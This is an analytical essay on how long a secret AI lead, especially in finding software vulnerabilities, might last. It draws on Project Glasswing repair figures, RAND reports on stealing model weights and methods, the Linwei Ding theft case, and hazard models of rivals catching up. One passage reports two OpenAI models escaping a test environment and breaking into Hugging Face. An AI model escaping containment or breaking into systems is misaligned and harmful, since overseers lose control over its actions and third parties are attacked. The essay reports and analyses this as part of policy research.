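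Similarly, when the codebreaking section Hut 8 could no longer read the U-boats' messages in March 1943, it still had its analysts, its bombes and its knowledge of Enigma, and it recovered in nine days.

### Repairing what Claude Mythos Preview found

Project Glasswing, in which Anthropic used Claude Mythos Preview to find flaws for software makers to repair, gives the best evidence of how quickly a stock of zero-days might disappear. Anthropic (2026) launched it on 7 April with partners including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and said the model had already found serious flaws in every major operating system and web browser. The project was a very large precautionary change, because the partners were repairing flaws without knowing whether any intelligence agency was using them.

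Companies that owned the code could fix flaws quickly. Anthropic's May update, *Project Glasswing* (2026), reports that Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser. Companies that scanned their own code with an ordinary Claude model repaired more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks.

Repairs to open-source software, which volunteers often maintain, went much more slowly. A public dashboard from Anthropic (2026) shows how far the flaws had got by 2 November:

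| Stage | Number of flaws |
|---|---|
| Candidates that Claude models found | 37,966 |
| Checked by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers, including 3,225 without an independent check | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Repaired, as far as Anthropic knows | 629 |

Maintainers had therefore repaired about 12 percent of the reported flaws and 1.7 percent of all the candidates. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), a critical analysis by a security company, gives a lower figure of 217 repairs because it counts only the entries marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger. Anthropic's figure is probably closer to the truth, since maintainers sometimes repair a flaw without announcing it, and VulnCheck has traced 442 published flaws to Anthropic. Most of the flaws were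 still open by either count.

The delay comes mainly from a shortage of people. Poireault (2026) writes in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* that Anthropic's reviewers could not keep up, so the company began sending unchecked reports to maintainers who asked for them. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data-transfer program curl, received 45 reports. Of the first 34 he analysed, 19 described no vulnerability and six described minor ones. Some maintainers had already asked Anthropic in May to slow down.

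A repair protects users only after they install it. The security firm Tuskira estimates that three to five months pass between a private report of a flaw and an installed repair in a large company, according to Help Net Security's *What the AI patch gap means for enterprise security* (2026). Companies commonly test a repair for two to six weeks in case it breaks something else. Meanwhile, attackers can study the published repair to learn where the flaw was, so a flaw that one agency held in secret may briefly become useful to many others.

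Suppose an agency had secretly held 100 flaws in the open-source programs that Anthropic scanned, and Anthropic's models had found every one. At the average rate of repair, the agency would have lost fewer than two of them by November. Using the average life of 6.9 years that Ablon and Bogart found for zero-days, it would normally expect to lose about eight in seven months:

1 − exp(−0.145 × 7 ÷ 12) = 0.08

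The estimate of two is probably too low, because Anthropic prioritises the most serious flaws, which are the ones an agency would want to keep. An agency that relied on flaws in Firefox might have lost far more. How long a stock of zero-days lasts seems to depend more on who maintains the software than on how good the defenders' model is.

The models could still find more flaws after the repairs. VulnCheck's figures show that Anthropic added nearly 12,000 candidate flaws between 8 September and 2 November. By August the company also had a successor model, Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes it as available for scanning customers' code. The Next Web's *Anthropic will give defenders what its strongest model finds* (2026) reports that most users receive the model's findings but cannot use it directly. Anthropic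 could therefore share a growing number of flaws while keeping control of the models that found them.

It is less clear that the ability was ever exclusive. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, flatly denies that Mythos is better than other models at finding vulnerabilities. Anthropic concedes that generally available models can find large numbers of flaws, but says Mythos is better at finding the most sophisticated ones and turning them into attacks. An OpenAI model matched Mythos Preview within weeks on the UK government's simulated network, described in the previous section.

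Others also found some of the same flaws. VulnCheck describes a flaw in OpenSSL that a company called AISLE found and repaired well before Anthropic reported it. In September, Garrity (2026) warned in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* that this would happen more often as unreported findings aged. Duplicates in the ledger then rose from 2 to 1,670 in two months, reaching 23 percent of its entries. But Anthropic updates the ledger in large batches, and its own models may have found some of the duplicates twice, so these figures don't measure how often others rediscovered the flaws.

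### How many people know the methods

A spy in an AI company could take a model's weights or the methods its developers used to train it. For the RAND report *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked 20 experts how an attacker might get the methods. The experts thought even the weakest attackers could often succeed by exploiting people, for example by getting an employee to talk too freely.

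A valuable AI method can be very short. The attention mechanism behind today's language models is simple enough to leak through an overheard phone call or party conversation. Many researchers and engineers also need to know a method to use it, and copies end up in code, documents and chat messages. A codebreaking centre could divide its work so that hardly anyone knew which networks it was reading, but an AI researcher who knows only one fragment of a training method may not be able to improve it.

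By one estimate, better methods have halved the computing power needed for a given result about every eight months. A rival that learned a full year's improvements could therefore train an equally good model with roughly a third of the computing power. But it would still need chips, data and engineers, and some methods give an advantage for only a few weeks before others discover them.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend dividing the work into compartments so fewer people know the whole method. The Army Security Agency did this around the end of 1948, after Weisband had already helped the Soviet Union. At the strictest levels of security, an AI company might have to restrict its researchers' travel and communications, which would slow their work. A company only a few months ahead could lose as much time to these precautions as it gained by preventing leaks.

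### Whether someone can steal the weights

Copying the weights gives a rival a working model without the cost of training it. An earlier RAND report (2024) cited training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running a stolen model would have cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens. The report also noted that at least one of the most capable models at the time, and arguably two, had already leaked irreversibly. Meta's language model appeared online in 2023, and the head of Mistral confirmed a leak in early 2024.

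The report defined five security levels. *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, explains that a company at Level 1 can keep out amateurs, one at Level 3 can resist criminal groups or disloyal insiders, and one at Level 5 can withstand a government that has made it a priority target. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by Irregular, the firm of one of the report's authors, counts 38 ways to attack.

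The size of a model's weights makes them harder to steal. Walker's key lists fitted on a few frames of film, but a leading model takes up terabytes. At 100 megabits a second, copying one terabyte takes about 22 hours. A company can limit how fast data leaves its servers and watch for large transfers.

In 2026 companies still did not say publicly which level they had reached. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues thought most leading developers might already have the basic protections for their methods and could probably start on Level 3. They expected Levels 4 and 5 to require big sacrifices and perhaps government help. The first version of a standard for Level 5, *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, appeared only in 2026. A company with a secret model would probably have to assume that a determined foreign government could steal it, though nobody outside the intelligence services can say how soon.

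Stolen weights are out of date as soon as the leader trains a better model. Suppose a rival steals the leader's best model and catches up, but then makes only half as much progress each month as the leader. A year later it will be six months behind. To stay level it would have to keep stealing, as the KGB kept getting new keys from Walker, and the leader may tighten its security after the first theft.

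### What the Google theft shows about insiders

Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, began uploading confidential files to a personal account on 21 May 2022. NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?* reports that he copied more than 1,000 of them, covering Google's AI chips and the software that links thousands of chips into a supercomputer. According to prosecutors cited in ABC News' *Chinese national arrested after allegedly stealing AI trade secrets from Google*, he avoided detection by pasting the material into a notes application and converting it to PDF files. He was also pitching his own company to investors in China, and had someone else scan his badge so that he seemed to be at work.

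Google questioned him in December 2023, more than 18 months after the copying began. He said he had only been keeping evidence of his work. He then resigned, and Google learned about his presentation to investors.

A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 of economic espionage and stealing trade secrets. In August the judge threw out the espionage convictions because prosecutors had not shown that Ding knew his actions would benefit the Chinese government, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). Ding received a sentence of one day less than a year. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* reported that the State Department later sanctioned his business network while he appealed his remaining convictions.

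Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* reports that the judge called Ding's theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble". If such a theft can go unnoticed for a year and a half, a professional spy could probably do much better. But Ding did not take a trained model, and copying Google's supercomputers would have taken enormous amounts of money and hardware. His case is also weak evidence of how often such thefts happen, because successful thieves do not appear in court.

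### Whether using the model gives it away

In July 2026 two OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more powerful unreleased model, escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, an online library of AI models. Conger writes in *Autonomous Threat* that Hugging Face recognised that an autonomous system was responsible but did not at first name OpenAI publicly. The public learned about the unreleased model the following week, when OpenAI admitted that its models had done it.

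An intelligence agency would be more careful, and its victims might never find out. Of the 442 published flaws that VulnCheck traced to Anthropic, it knows of only two that have been used in attacks. Most of the others may have been of little use to attackers, but the count would also leave out any that were used without being noticed.

The ability to find new flaws also affects when an agency should use one. In Axelrod's model, a source that is likely to be exposed by use should be saved for high stakes. An agency that can replace a lost flaw in a day has less to lose, so it can act on smaller occasions. But many attacks with unknown flaws in a short time would suggest that somebody had a new way of finding them. The agency might lose very little with each attack, but the attacks together might still reveal its AI model, much as the sinkings of tanker submarines pointed to a common source.

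### A rival six months behind

Leaks and thefts can happen at any time, so a reasonable rough model gives them a constant hazard, meaning the same chance of happening each month if they haven't happened yet. A rival's own research is different because it becomes more likely to succeed as time passes. A company six months behind is unlikely to catch up next week and will probably have caught up within a year. With a constant hazard and an average catch-up time of six months, the leader would have a 37 percent chance of still being alone after six months. After a year it would have a 14 percent chance, which seems too high if the rival is making steady progress.

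Suppose an agency finishes a secret model on 1 January and its closest rival is six months behind. If nobody leaks or steals anything, the agency has the ability to itself until about 1 July. With a yearly hazard h of leaks and thefts, and a deadline D in years, the average time alone is

(1 − exp(−hD)) ÷ h

The table gives the result in months for several hazards. Nobody knows the true hazard for an AI company, so these are only illustrations.

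| Yearly hazard of a leak or theft | Rival 6 months behind | Rival 12 months behind | Rival 24 months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.8 | 5.2 | 5.9 |
| 1 | 4.7 | 7.6 | 10.4 |
| 0.5 | 5.3 | 9.4 | 15.2 |
| None | 6 | 12 | 24 |

If the agency removes a hazard of 1 a year, its advantage lasts only about five and a half weeks longer when the rival is six months behind, but more than a year longer when the rival is two years behind. Secrecy therefore helps a leader more the further ahead it is.

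The flaws that the agency found in the spring could stay open after the rival matched its model. If that happened on 1 July and the rival immediately began finding and reporting the same flaws, large companies would install the repairs between October and December, based on Tuskira's estimate. In open-source software, many of the flaws would probably stay open into the following year. But if the rival used its model to attack instead, the agency would have to share the flaws and might also become a target.

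If both sides progress at the same speed, the agency can keep each new ability to itself for only six months, but it can stay six months ahead for years as the rival matches each of its models in turn. To keep an ability to itself for longer, it has to progress faster than the rival. If it makes one and a half times as much progress each month, the rival will need 12 months to match anything the agency first achieves a year from now.

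The deadline also comes later if the rival depends on distillation, which a hidden model would deny it.

### Whether AI research could make a lead last

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom considered how a small lead in AI might become permanent. He compared how far ahead one project is of the next with the time AI would need to go from roughly human ability to far beyond it. If that took only days, a project a few months ahead could finish before anyone else began. It might then gain what Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage, large enough for complete world domination. If the change took decades, several projects would probably go through it at about the same time.

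This could happen without any change in the lag. Suppose ability doubles every six months on both sides, so that a leader six months ahead has twice its rival's ability. The leader's model then becomes good enough to speed up AI research, and its ability starts to double every month. Six months later, the rival reaches the point where the speed-up begins. It is still six months behind, but the leader has doubled its ability six more times and now has 64 times the rival's ability (2⁶). The rival will go through the same speed-up unless the leader uses those months to stop it.

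The lag would grow if the leader also had more chips for its AI researchers. Transformer's *DeepSeek's boss made the case for export controls* reports that OpenAI planned to run an automated research assistant on about eight times as much effective computing power as DeepSeek had in total. DeepSeek's chief executive told investors he needed 200,000 of Huawei's new chips to train a leading model but could get only 16,000. He expected the shortage to last at least three years.

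This makes a widening lead over Chinese companies plausible, but it applies less to OpenAI's American competitors, who have plenty of chips. It is also uncertain how much faster research would become, because automated researchers still have to wait for experiments to run, and improvements may get harder to find as the easy ones run out.

### Theft and sabotage

*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in 2025, describes how theft could undo much of such a lead. Chinese agents steal the weights of the leading American company's model, and its Chinese rival stays close enough that the Americans are afraid to slow down. The American company still keeps its lead because it has more computing power and trains better models. The scenario is a forecast written as a story, so it cannot show that such a theft will succeed, but the weak security RAND describes makes it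 believable.

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that a government might sabotage a rival's AI project, rather than wait to catch up, if it feared the rival was about to gain lasting control through AI. It might begin by secretly corrupting a training run, and in an extreme case it could bomb the data centres. Hendrycks and his co-authors think the threat of sabotage could deter governments from trying to get so far ahead, and they call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction.

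A government can only sabotage a project it knows about, so secrecy would protect the leader for a time. Large data centres are hard to hide because they use so much electricity, but outsiders could easily miss a better training method running on computers they already knew about. A suspicious rival might then attack too late, or attack a project less advanced than it feared. The threat of sabotage also deters the leader only if the leader believes the rival would risk a war, and it may doubt that.

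### How slow adoption changes the value of a lead

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, expect powerful AI to spread slowly. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they distinguish between progress in AI methods, the development of useful products, and the adoption of those products by organisations. They argue that adoption may take decades, because people have to change how they work and regulators demand proof that a system is safe. A company with a model six months ahead of its rivals' might therefore gain little before they caught up.

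The slow repairs after Project Glasswing support part of this argument. A model could find flaws in thousands of places, but people still had to check them, write fixes and install them. An army or a government ministry might need even longer to reorganise its work around a new model.

Hacking could be an exception to Narayanan and Kapoor's argument because an attacker does not need the target's cooperation. A company hoping to transform hospitals has to wait for them to adopt its product, while an intelligence agency can break into their computers with a small team. Slow institutions would also make a secret model more valuable, since the flaws it found would stay unpatched for longer. The argument therefore applies better to economic and military power as a whole than to secret access to computers.

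### Where the comparison with codebreaking fails

A country that learns its ciphers are being read can switch to one-time pads, but it has no comparable remedy if it learns that a rival has a better AI model. It could repair the flaws the model has found, which would end much of the rival's advantage in hacking. But it could not stop the rival from using the model to design better weapons or do research faster, so those advantages would remain almost intact.

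Several codebreakers can also use the same source without losing it. By the CIA's account, several other countries were reading messages from Crypto AG's machines, and this did not stop the CIA from reading them too. But an AI company loses its lead once a second company has an equally good model, even if both keep their work secret.

Past codebreaking advantages are therefore a poor guide to how long an AI lead would last. Few outsiders could look for the flaws in Crypto AG's machines, whereas the leading AI companies have several well-funded rivals working on the same problems.
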